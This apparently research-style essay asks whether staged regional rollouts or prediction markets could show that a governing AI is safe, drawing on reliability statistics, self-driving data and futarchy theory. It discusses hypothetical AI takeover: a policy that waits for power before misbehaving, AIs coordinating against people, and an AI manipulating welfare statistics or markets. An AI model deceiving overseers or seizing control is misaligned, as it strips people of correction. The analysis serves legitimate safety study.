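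$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for any $n$ above 30. If a surgeon has done 100 operations without a certain complication, its true rate could still be 3%.

If an AI governs ten regions for 30 years without a failure, those 300 region-years put an upper bound of about 1% a year on its failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but the record cannot rule out 1%. At that rate, governing 200 regions for 50 years, or 10,000 region-years, would produce about 100 disasters. A single failure in the original 300 region-years would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the AI would then need roughly 174 more region-years without a failure to bring it back to 1%.

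Engineers who write software for aircraft and nuclear reactors have faced this problem for decades. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common civil aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This requirement is not too strict, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

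Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should expect of a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, if the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of running for another billion. By the same formula, an AI that had governed well for ten years would have one chance in eleven of governing well for the next hundred.

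Observers usually have some opinion in advance, based for example on how carefully the engineers worked. This helps, but much of the final confidence then comes from that opinion and not from the trial. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a program that engineers can test for only 1,000 hours, when they want an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failing. The engineers would essentially have to believe this before the test began.

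Reviews between stages would let people correct or retrain the AI, but corrections bring diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, engineers removed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The engineers had found the common faults first, and the rare ones remained. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so people cannot simply assume that the old policy's clean record applies to the corrected one.

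### From 100 test cars to a taxi service

Self-driving cars show how slowly such evidence accumulates and how strong it can eventually become. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

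On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that cars are safe enough for mass use before allowing it. Mass use provides far more evidence, but only after people have taken the risk. Strigini's own criticism was that people always know more about a car than how many miles it has driven. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore combines road tests with limited prior knowledge about a car, and finds that this can support useful, cautious claims. But Strigini says strong claims remain hard to prove and still depend heavily on how much confidence people can justify before the driving starts.

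A rollout has since supplied much of the missing evidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about three such crashes instead of 58.

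The evidence from any one city can be much weaker. Over the first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta that Waymo (2026) analysed, human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes, and Waymo's cars had none. But an average human driver would also have a 30% chance of having none over that distance. Crashes that cause any injury are more common, so the same miles were enough to show a statistically significant 86% reduction in them.

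Within a few years, people in the first region with an AI government would have good evidence about how it handles late pensions and hospital queues, but very little about how it would handle famine or civil war.

### One policy in every region

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, and regions governed by the same policy are not independent. Suppose the AI has a flaw that makes it freeze everybody's savings, but only in a worldwide banking crisis. Such a crisis would strike all ten regions in the same year. Thirty years in ten regions would then count as only 30 trials of this flaw, so the upper bound on its annual chance would be about 10% instead of 1%. The rollout would have to run for more years to lower that bound, however many regions it covered.

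Shared flaws also make failures harder to survive. If 200 regions each have an independent 1% chance of disaster every year, they will suffer about 100 disasters in 50 years, but other regions will nearly always be able to send help. If all 200 can only fail together, with the same 1% chance each year, the expected number of regional disasters is still 100. But there is about a 60% chance of no disaster in those 50 years and a 40% chance of at least one year in which every region fails, with none left to help.

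Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that if an examiner suspects the trials are correlated, a growing record of successes can eventually justify less confidence in the software. In some cases, a few failures would justify more confidence than none. One reason is that even a very reliable program should fail occasionally if the trials are independent. If it never fails, each trial may just be repeating the one before, in which case 10,000 trials without a failure provide little more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao conclude that testing is futile unless examiners have a certain amount of confidence before it begins.

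Giving each region a different AI would reduce this problem but not remove it. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions together improved reliability, but much less than if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were difficult for all of them. Different AIs trained on much the same human writing could well have similar weaknesses.

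Each stage of a rollout also differs from the one before, which limits how much earlier evidence people can reuse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Even if an examiner is 90% sure that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old season can replace only about 120 from the new one. If the examiner already has 200 clean scenarios from the new season, adding those 1,000 raises the minimum justified confidence that the car is safe enough from 84% to 90%. More driving in the old season would then add very little, because the examiner's prior beliefs limit how much it can count.

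In that example, the next season is probably easier than the last. A governing AI would face harder problems at each stage, and fewer people would be able to stop it, so an examiner could hardly be 90% sure that the next stage was no more dangerous than the last.

People could respond by keeping each step of the rollout small compared with the record of safe operation before it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, which Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving cars. Engineers tie each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead, and they become more confident in these predictions as safe operation continues. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, for example, an observer with no prior opinion could be 95% confident of one more clean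 region-year after seeing 19. This is a sensible way to limit the risk of flaws that could appear at any stage, but it doesn't help with a flaw that appears only when the AI has enough power.

### Gains that come from the neighbours

A pilot can also mislead when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a country has ten regions with 100,000 jobs each. An AI starts governing one region and cuts taxes for employers, which draws 1,000 jobs from each of the other nine. The pilot region now has 109,000 jobs and the others have 99,000 each. An analyst who compares them concludes that the policy creates 10,000 jobs per region, even though the total number of jobs in the country has not changed.

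One might hope that the mistake would become obvious as the rollout grew. But suppose that every region with the policy continues to take 1,000 jobs from every region without it:

| Regions with the policy | Jobs in each of them | Jobs in each other region | Difference | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109,000 | 99,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 95,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 9 | 101,000 | 91,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
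| 10 | 100,000 | none left | none | 1,000,000 |

At every stage but the last, regions with the policy show the same large advantage in jobs over regions without it. Once all ten regions have adopted it, they have the jobs they started with and less tax revenue. An analyst could discover earlier that the policy adds no jobs by tracking the total number of jobs across all ten regions, or by noticing that the regions without the policy do worse as more of their neighbours adopt it. In a real country, though, the total also changes for other reasons, so a small pilot's effect on it would be hard to see.

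*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment designed to measure this kind of effect. The French government was paying private agencies to help young, educated job seekers find work. In each of 235 local areas, the researchers randomly set the share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then chose the individuals at random. This let them compare people who were not offered help in areas where others were with similar people in areas where nobody was offered it.

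After eight months, job seekers in the programme were more likely to have found stable work than those outside it. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported that as a success. But part of the gain came at the expense of eligible job seekers who had not been offered help, especially where jobs were scarce. The gain was also temporary, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

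Examiners could improve the early stages of a rollout by varying how many regions in each part of the world came under the AI. This method works best when the parts have little effect on one another, as with local job markets in France. But a governing policy would also affect currencies, migration and the climate, which connect every region to the others.

A policy can also fail at scale because different people carry it out. Earlier trials in western Kenya had found that pupils learned more when a school got an extra teacher on a short-term contract. The Kenyan government then planned to hire 18,000 such teachers. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) studied 192 schools as the programme expanded, randomly assigning each to get a contract teacher through a charity, one through the government, or none. Test scores rose in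 the charity's schools but not in the government's.

Bold and colleagues traced the difference to weaker implementation and to the political opposition that a national programme provoked, including from the teachers' union. An AI might avoid much of the implementation problem, since the same software could run in every region. Political opposition could be a worse problem for an AI than it was for the Kenyan government. Armies, companies and political parties elsewhere may tolerate an experiment in one small region but would have strong reasons to resist when the rollout reached them. A peaceful pilot would show little about how the AI treats organised opponents.

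### The first critical try

A governing AI might also behave well in every region until it had enough power to keep what it held. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI is capable enough that a failure would kill everyone. He accepted that people can learn a lot from weaker systems first. But people usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, and nobody would be left to try again after this failure. He thought that if people could go back four years in time after every such catastrophe, they would find out within a century which ideas worked.

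Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides history into the time before AI could kill everyone if it preferred to and the time after. People can run tests only in the first period, but they need the results to hold in the second. The supplement compares this to making a colleague the dictator of your country. You could first make him the mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople would be watching him, and they could still beat him up and refuse him the real job. He would not have had the chance to order the army to intimidate parliament, so you would not know whether he would take it.

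The supplement accepts that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have a strong theory. A good enough theory of how AIs think might let people predict an AI's behaviour in the capital from its behaviour in the town. But nobody could test that theory in the conditions that matter most. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in a vast number of cases, but it would have failed for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Before relativity, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who refused to approve the flight because of this discrepancy would have been right, but would have seemed absurdly cautious.

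There is less doubt that a governing policy will face a critical try, because the last stage of the rollout deliberately gives the AI power over everyone who could remove it. The critical try could also come earlier, without anyone noticing. An AI that governed 60 of the 200 regions might already be able to take the others by force, or might control something they need, such as their food supply.

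### Spreading the power

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. Carlsmith also points out that a critical try need not be frightening. If a new bottle of water contained a deadly poison, someone who sipped from it could not learn from the mistake, but the water almost certainly isn't poisoned. People have also done very difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, after practising in similar enough but less dangerous settings. Carlsmith's central worry is that people may be unable to learn enough about AI in this way.

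For AI, Carlsmith defines the critical try as the first time AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. One AI might have this advantage alone. Carlsmith thinks people could prevent that, and should try to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI. This would be difficult if one AI could improve or copy itself very quickly.

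Even if no single AI could take over, several might do so together. This is harder to prevent, because people would probably need some powerful AIs to restrain the others, and the AIs might all cooperate against the people. Carlsmith suggests limiting the AIs' opportunities to coordinate and relying, where possible, on tools that are not agents and on defences that people can check for themselves.

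AIs could also disempower people without coordinating, if many of them sought power separately. A war might prompt many of them to try at once, and cutting their communications would not prevent that. If their attempts came months or years apart, people would have more time to deal with each one.

Rolling out a single policy region by region would concentrate power. Carlsmith would count the policy's copies as one agent if they share an origin and work towards the same outcome in the world, so 200 regional governments run by copies of the same AI could be one AI with a decisive advantage. People could instead give different regions to different AIs and keep armies and courts under human control, which might avoid a critical try for some time. But none of those AIs would have open-ended authority over the world, so people would have avoided the critical try by not deploying a governing policy.

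Yudkowsky and Soares are sceptical of plans in which superintelligent AIs police one another. They argue in their supplement that people would get only one chance to find out whether such a plan works, as with a single AI. That seems right for AIs so powerful that people could not intervene if the plan failed. The objection is weaker if people divide power early, while the AIs are still limited and a failed arrangement in one part of the world can be repaired from another.

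### What the earlier stages still teach

The earlier stages still have some value despite the argument about critical tries. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?*, a short forum post about Yudkowsky's essay, supposes that non-critical tries give some data and asks whether that data is enough. The answer depends on what kind of failure people are worried about.

Suppose examiners think there is a 50% chance that a policy is good, a 40% chance that it is careless and a 10% chance that it is waiting for an opportunity to seize power. A good policy has a 99% chance of getting through the early stages without a serious failure, and so does one that is waiting. A careless policy has only a 10% chance. After a clean rollout, the examiners should update their beliefs as follows:

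| Kind of policy | Before the rollout | After a clean rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 78% |
| Careless | 40% | 6% |
| Waiting for an opportunity | 10% | 16% |

The rollout has made it much more likely that the policy is good, almost entirely by ruling out carelessness. It has also raised the chance that the policy is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, because such a policy passes the early stages as easily as a good one.

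The assumption that a waiting policy never reveals itself may be too pessimistic. Carlsmith notes that people might catch and learn from failed takeover attempts by AIs. An AI might misjudge its chances, or copies might disagree about when to act. If the waiting policy had a 50% chance of revealing itself in the early stages, its share after a clean rollout would be about 8% instead of 16%.

Early stages can also test the examiners. Before each stage, they could publish predictions, including how many people will move away, which decisions courts will overturn and what the AI will get wrong. If their predictions kept failing as the AI moved from one region to ten, nobody should trust their predictions for 200. A good record would be evidence that they understand how the policy's effects change with scale, but all of their predictions would have been about an AI that other people could still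 remove.

### Rollouts that people can reverse

A stage of a rollout protects people only if they can act on what they learn from it. Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of being good, with a long-run value of 100, and a 20% chance of being bad, with a value of −1,000. Putting it in charge immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. Now suppose people start with one region and, if the policy is bad, discover this and remove it after a loss of 10. The expected value rises to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78.

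But if there is a chance $r$ that they try to remove a bad policy and fail, the expected value becomes

$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times \big[10(1-r) + 1{,}000\,r\big] = 78 - 198r$$

which is negative once $r$ is above about 0.39. The pilot region provides the same information whatever $r$ is, but the information is worth much less when people may be unable to use it.

People can lose the practical ability to reverse a rollout while keeping the legal right to do so. Former officials take other jobs, companies rebuild their systems around the AI, and removing it would stop pension payments. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that a process can be critical even if people can stop it, since the result is the same if they won't. Slow results make this loss of practical control more likely. If a harm from the first stage takes 30 years to appear and each stage lasts five years, the AI will have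 been through six stages before anyone sees the harm.

People could maintain their ability to govern through practice, for example by taking one region back from the AI for a month every year, using staff who had trained for it. This would be expensive, but it would show whether human officials could still do the work. It would show less about whether the AI would give up control permanently. Even after 30 successful handovers, the chance of a failed one could still be as high as about 10%, and an AI that expected to get the region back in a month would have little reason to resist.

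Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reaffirmed the basic message of their earlier argument. They wrote that when the necessary evidence is out of reach, people can refuse to deploy a system, deploy it with limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement for the early part of its life. The third option is openly a political decision about acceptable risk, so nobody has to overstate the evidence. Such a decision could be reasonable for a first region whose residents have agreed to the experiment. The last stage of a rollout would need the strictest requirement, since everyone would bear the risk and nobody could withdraw.

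Karl Popper gave the classic defence of gradual reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which people change one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the criminal courts, then look for unwanted results and correct them. If such a reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and usually repairable. Reformers also have a fair chance of finding the cause, whereas someone who rebuilds a whole society at once cannot tell which of the many changes did the harm. Popper added that rebuilding a society inconveniences so many people that its planners learn to ignore complaints, including reasonable ones that would have shown them their mistakes.

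Popper's argument is a good reason to prefer a staged rollout to an immediate transfer of power, and to let an AI run one institution before it runs two. But Popper also thought the central question of politics is how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. The last stage of a rollout would remove the institutions that limit this damage. A series of small steps is not piecemeal reform in Popper's sense if one of them takes away people's power to correct the others.

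A critic of Popper could answer that some good changes cannot happen gradually. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in September 1967, because a trial on only some of the roads would have caused crashes. If the greatest benefits of an AI government came only from coordinating the whole world at once, regional trials could not show them, and a cautious world might never obtain them. But the Swedes already knew that driving on the right worked, because their neighbours did it, and they could have switched back. People taking the last step towards a world-governing AI would have no such example to learn from and might be unable to reverse the step.

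## What prediction markets can show

Nobody can test the last stage of a rollout in advance, but people can bet on how it would turn out. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a certain event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on a drought trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively think a drought is about 30% likely, since anyone who thought it much more likely could expect to profit by buying. These forecasts can be quite good. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that on Manifold, a site with thousands of such markets, events with a price near 40% have happened about 40% of the time.

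In a conditional market, the organisers refund every bet if a stated condition isn't met. A decision market is a set of conditional markets, one for each possible decision. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2013) proposed futarchy, a form of government based on this idea. Voters would say what they want, and their elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise it.

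### Reading a price on AI government

Suppose officials define a welfare index from 0 to 100 and plan to measure it ten years from now. They open one market on the index's value if the AI governs and another on its value if the AI doesn't. Each contract pays one cent per point. If the first trades at 72 cents and the second at 64, traders expect the index to be eight points higher under the AI.

A prediction market seems to provide the estimate that the other methods could not. Traders can draw on historical records, simulations and pilot regions without having to agree on how to combine them. An engineer who privately doubts the AI also has a financial reason to bet against it.

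A market price reflects an average of the possible outcomes, so it can hide the risk of a disaster. A price of 72 cents could mean that everyone expects an index of about 72, or that there is a 90% chance of 80 and a 10% chance of zero. Organisers can deal with this by opening separate markets on particular disasters.

A prediction market can collect what traders know, but it can't supply facts that none of them has. If a reservoir's operators have never released water, the price of a bet on what a release would do can reflect only the traders' guesses.

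### Outcomes that come with a decision

The price of a conditional contract may mislead the people who use it, even when traders are well informed. It estimates what will happen if people make a decision, which can differ from what the decision causes. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give the example of a health measure that governments can get approved only when many people are dying. A market could correctly forecast more deaths with the measure than without it, even if the measure saves lives.

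The same thing could happen with a governing AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a world crisis, and that without the AI the index will be 40 in a crisis and 80 otherwise. The AI would add ten points in either case. People are desperate in a crisis and hand over power with probability 90%, but in calm times they do so with probability only 10%. The expected values are then

$$\text{if the AI governs: } 0.9 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 90 = 54$$

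$$\text{if it does not: } 0.1 \times 40 + 0.9 \times 80 = 76$$

The AI appears to lower welfare by 22 points when it would raise it by 10. If people handed over power mainly in good times, a harmful AI could look beneficial for the same reason. This confounding also makes doctors' most aggressive treatments look deadly in medical records, because the sickest patients tend to get them.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that the problem would remain even if officials promised to follow the prices regardless of their own mood. Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into an actual market.

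### The coin that traded at 90 cents

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson recounts a market that offered contracts on two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always landed on the same side, and there was a 59% chance that side was heads. The organiser would reveal which side coin B landed on 24 hours before trading closed, then flip whichever coin had the higher price and refund all bets on the other. Contracts on the flipped coin would pay $1 if it landed heads.

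Everyone knew that coin A was slightly more likely to land heads, yet before the reveal coin B traded at about 90 cents. The price was high because a buyer couldn't lose. If coin B always landed heads, its price would rise after the reveal, the organiser would flip it, and someone who had paid $x$ dollars for a contract would gain $1-x$. If coin B always landed tails, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip coin A, and the buyer would get a refund. The contract was therefore worth buying at any price below $1.

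The break-even price is lower if the market sometimes chooses the wrong coin. Let α be the chance that it does so after the reveal, whichever kind of coin B is. The break-even price is the chance of heads among the cases in which somebody flips coin B:

$$x = \frac{0.59(1-\alpha)}{0.59(1-\alpha) + 0.41\alpha}$$

The break-even price is $1 if α, the chance of a mistake, is zero. Traders priced coin B at 90 cents, as if α were about 0.14, although some may just have been unwilling to tie up their funds for a small profit. If α is 0.5, the coin is chosen at random and the break-even price is 59 cents, coin B's true chance of heads.

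Traders do not appear to have staked real money in the usual sense, because Manifold runs on a currency called mana. Rasooly and Rozzi explain that users could buy mana with dollars but not change it back, and that Manifold discontinued its markets in a cash-redeemable currency in February 2025, before the coin market opened. The calculation above does not depend on the currency, though, so traders with real money at stake would have had the same reason to bid up coin B.

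Early prices in this market were misleading, but the final decision was sensible. By the time trading closed, everyone knew which kind of coin B was, so the better coin had the higher price. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which prices can mislead until the end. Each day the organiser draws a random whole number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends the market immediately, a 2 reveals which kind of coin B is, and any other number changes nothing.

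The market is then equally likely to end before the reveal or after it. If it ends before, the organiser flips coin B as long as its price is higher, and the contract is worth 59 cents on average. If it ends after, the organiser flips coin B only if it always lands heads. The break-even price before any reveal is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.59 + 0.5 \times 0.59 \times 1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.59} \approx 0.74$$

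Coin B therefore trades above coin A every day until the reveal, and if the market ends first, the organiser flips the worse coin.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both versions and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. But in both, traders set a price, news arrives and then somebody decides. Hanson calls the result decision selection bias and has discussed it since 1999. Organisers can avoid it by announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people with the decision-makers' information trade. If nobody knows in advance when the right time to decide will be, organisers can open a new market before each possible decision and include waiting as an option.

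Suppose a governing AI has an 80% chance of being good, with an index of 90, and a 20% chance of being disastrous, with an index of zero. Without the AI, the index would be 75. Deploying it immediately gives an expected index of 72, which is worse than not deploying it. But if traders expect an inspection before the decision, and expect it to catch any disastrous AI, they will price the AI contract at 90 cents, because they expect a refund if the AI fails the inspection. Officials who see 90 against 75 might then skip the inspection and deploy the AI, for an expected index of only 72.

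With Hanson's extra option, the officials would see three prices. Deploying now would trade at 72 cents and rejecting the AI at 75. Waiting for the inspection would trade at

$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 75 = 87$$

cents, so the market would recommend the inspection. For news that comes from outside the market, Hanson's reply seems right.

News can also come from the trading itself. Suppose many traders each know a little about how the economy will do over the next decade, and they all believe an AI government is more likely to be approved when traders are optimistic. Approval then becomes a sign of a strong economy, which raises the value of the AI contract whatever the AI does. The belief can sustain itself, because a trader who ignored it would lose money. Announcing the date of the decision does not help, since the information is revealed through the prices.

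Hanson also mentions a remedy that works in this case, using prices conditional on random decisions. If a lottery puts the AI in charge, traders can infer nothing about the economy from the fact that it was chosen. But the lottery must give the AI a real chance of being deployed.

### Why a trader might lie

A lottery is also necessary for a different reason. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two software developers, A and B. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but knows that A's chance is 70%.

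Suppose a manager will hire either A or B for a project, whichever has the higher forecast in a prediction market that pays experts for improving its forecasts. If an expert honestly raises A's forecast to 70% but B's is still higher, the manager hires B, the organisers cancel the market on A, and the expert earns nothing. But if the expert also pretends that B is incompetent and lowers B's forecast to 69%, the manager hires A, and the market pays the expert for correcting A's forecast. The organisers can't score the false forecast for B because B never does the project.

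The quadratic score, a common payment rule, gives an expected reward of $2(q-p)^2$ for moving a yes-or-no forecast from $p$ to the true chance $q$. At $1,000 per unit of score, the expert earns an average of $1{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = \$20$ from the lie, which lowers the manager's chance of finishing on time by ten percentage points.

A later example is more worrying for AI government, because an expert gains by misleading the decision-maker. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert honestly corrected the forecast, the company would choose wind and the expert would earn nothing. So the expert corrects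 the forecast for solar but also claims that wind has no chance. The company then picks solar, and the expert expects a score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Likewise, someone who discovered that an AI would govern worse than the market believed could profit only if the AI took power.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) were the first to analyse this problem formally. They studied the most natural rule, in which the decision-maker takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. They proved that under this rule, a decision market run by an automated market maker always leaves an agent some way to gain by misreporting. In Chen and colleagues' summary, no scoring rule (the formula that sets payments) can make honest reporting the best strategy for every forecast under this decision rule.

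### Every option needs a chance

Chen and colleagues then proved that a payment rule can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy if and only if every option has a positive chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. This condition is called full support.

A payment rule can make every expert strictly prefer to report honestly only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose one option has no chance of being chosen, and two experts disagree about that option but agree about all the others. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both experts. If the first expert's honest report has a higher expected payment than the second's, it does so for both of them, so the second expert has no reason to prefer reporting honestly.

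To show that the condition is also sufficient, Chen and colleagues start with an ordinary payment rule that rewards honesty and divide each payment by the chance of the option that was chosen. If $d_a$ is the chance of option $a$, and $s_a$ is the expected ordinary payment for a forecast about it, the expert expects

$$\sum_a d_a \times \frac{1}{d_a}\, s_a = \sum_a s_a$$

The chances of choosing each action cancel out, just as importance weights correct for how often a logging policy took each action. Experts can still influence the decision, but they can't make money by doing so.

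Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. An honest expert improves the forecast for A. The manager hires A only 1% of the time, but the payment is then 100 times as large, so the expert still expects $20. If the expert also lowers B's forecast to 69%, the manager will probably hire A, and the correction to A's forecast is again worth $20 on average. But 1% of the time the manager hires B, and the expert owes 100 times the ordinary penalty for a forecast that was 11 points too low. The expected penalty is $1{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.11^2 = \$24.20$, so the lie loses $4.20 on average.

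For a governing AI, the same method requires a real chance of deployment even if every trader forecasts a catastrophe. If that chance is 1%, the organisers must multiply payments by 100, and their possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. If payments could reach $1 million before being multiplied, a one-in-10,000 chance of deployment would require a budget of $10 billion. If the AI would kill everyone, even that chance would mean about 800,000 deaths on average.

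People would also have to believe that officials would follow the lottery's result. Chen and colleagues admit that even the manager has this problem, since deliberately risking the choice of the slower developer is "simply not credible behavior". If traders thought officials would ignore a lottery result that put a disastrous AI in charge, they would expect never to lose money by lying about that AI.

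*Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) shows how organisers could run a decision market with ordinary tradable contracts and pass the risk of large payments to an insurer. The insurance would protect the organisers' budget but not the people who would have to live under the AI.

### Advice without a lottery

A decision-maker who needs only a recommendation can avoid the lottery. Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that, for a broad class of preferences, a decision-maker can pay a single expert so that the expert expects to earn the most by recommending the option the decision-maker would prefer. For example, officials could pay the expert $1,000 for each point on the welfare index after the decision. An expert who expected 72 points with the AI and 75 without it would recommend rejecting the AI, and officials could reject it without holding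 a lottery.

But officials would learn little about why, or by how much, the other option was worse. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2020 that when reports determine the decision, an expert can be made to reveal truthfully only the expected value of the recommended action. This method also gives up a market's main advantage, combining what many people know. And it assumes that the expert has no personal stake in the decision, but everyone would have a stake in who governs the world.

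*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) keeps several experts but makes them compete, so that one expert's gain is always another's loss. Suppose two experts know the same facts about the AI. If one steers officials towards an option with an easily predicted outcome, the other can predict it equally well, so neither gains. Hudson proved that this competition removes the incentive to influence the decision, and that officials can then take the option they prefer without a lottery. In a toy environment, training on this kind of score made predictions more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour agents had learned earlier.

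This is an exception to the argument for a lottery. But competition rewards an expert for knowing more than a rival, even if neither knows enough. If both experts wrongly believed that a governing AI would give up power when asked, the score would give neither a reason to doubt it. Both experts might also be AIs that would gain more from the deployment than any payment could offset.

### Collecting the winnings

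Even an honest trader must expect to be paid to take part. Suppose deploying the AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and a 90% chance of producing an index of 90. If extinction counts as zero, the expected index is 81. Without the AI the index would be 85, so deployment is a bad idea.

Someone who knew all this could not profit by selling AI contracts at 90 cents. The seller pays out 90 cents and breaks even if humanity survives, and is not alive to spend the winnings if it doesn't. Traders therefore have no incentive to push the price down to 81, so it stays near 90, which favors deployment.

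Pessimists can bet on extinction by taking their winnings first. An optimist could agree to pay a pessimist $100 on the day the AI takes power, and the pessimist could agree to repay $111 ten years later if both are alive. Ignoring interest, the bet is fair if the chance of extinction is 10%. But the optimist would also want a higher repayment if the pessimist seemed likely to spend the money and default, so it would be hard to tell how much of the $11 reflected fear of the AI.

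Long delays weaken the incentive to correct a price even when everyone expects to survive. Suppose the organisers will measure the index in fifty years, and a trader knows that a contract selling for 60 cents will pay 70 on average. Buying it earns about 0.3% a year, less than many savings accounts. The organisers could invest the stakes so that traders also earned interest, but few people would do months of research for an extra 0.3% a year on money they might not live to collect. They could also settle the contracts on early results, but they would then have to trust that those results predict the later ones.

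Somebody also has to measure the welfare index. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* says that the agencies doing this should ideally have enough redundancy and monitoring to deter most corruption, and enough independence that changes in other institutions don't substantially and systematically change the values they declare. If traders expected a governing AI to use its control of the statistical offices to inflate the index, they would pay more for the AI contract, and its price would accurately forecast the inflated index without showing whether welfare would improve.

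The AI might also trade. Hanson's remedy for decision selection bias relies on informed insiders, and the AI would probably know more about its own plans than anyone else. But ordinary insiders can seldom determine the outcome of a bet, whereas the AI could bet on a low index and then lower it. The courts that would normally punish this would be under its authority.

### Moving the price

People with a stake in the decision may be willing to lose money on bets to get the decision they want. Chen and colleagues exclude such outside interests from their model. To test how well markets resist manipulation, Rasooly and Rozzi intervened in a random subset of 817 Manifold markets. They raised the price by five percentage points in some, lowered it by five in others, and left the rest alone.

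| Time after the trades | Gap between the raised and lowered groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| One week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders corrected less than half of the change in two months. A smaller experiment on 110 markets with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

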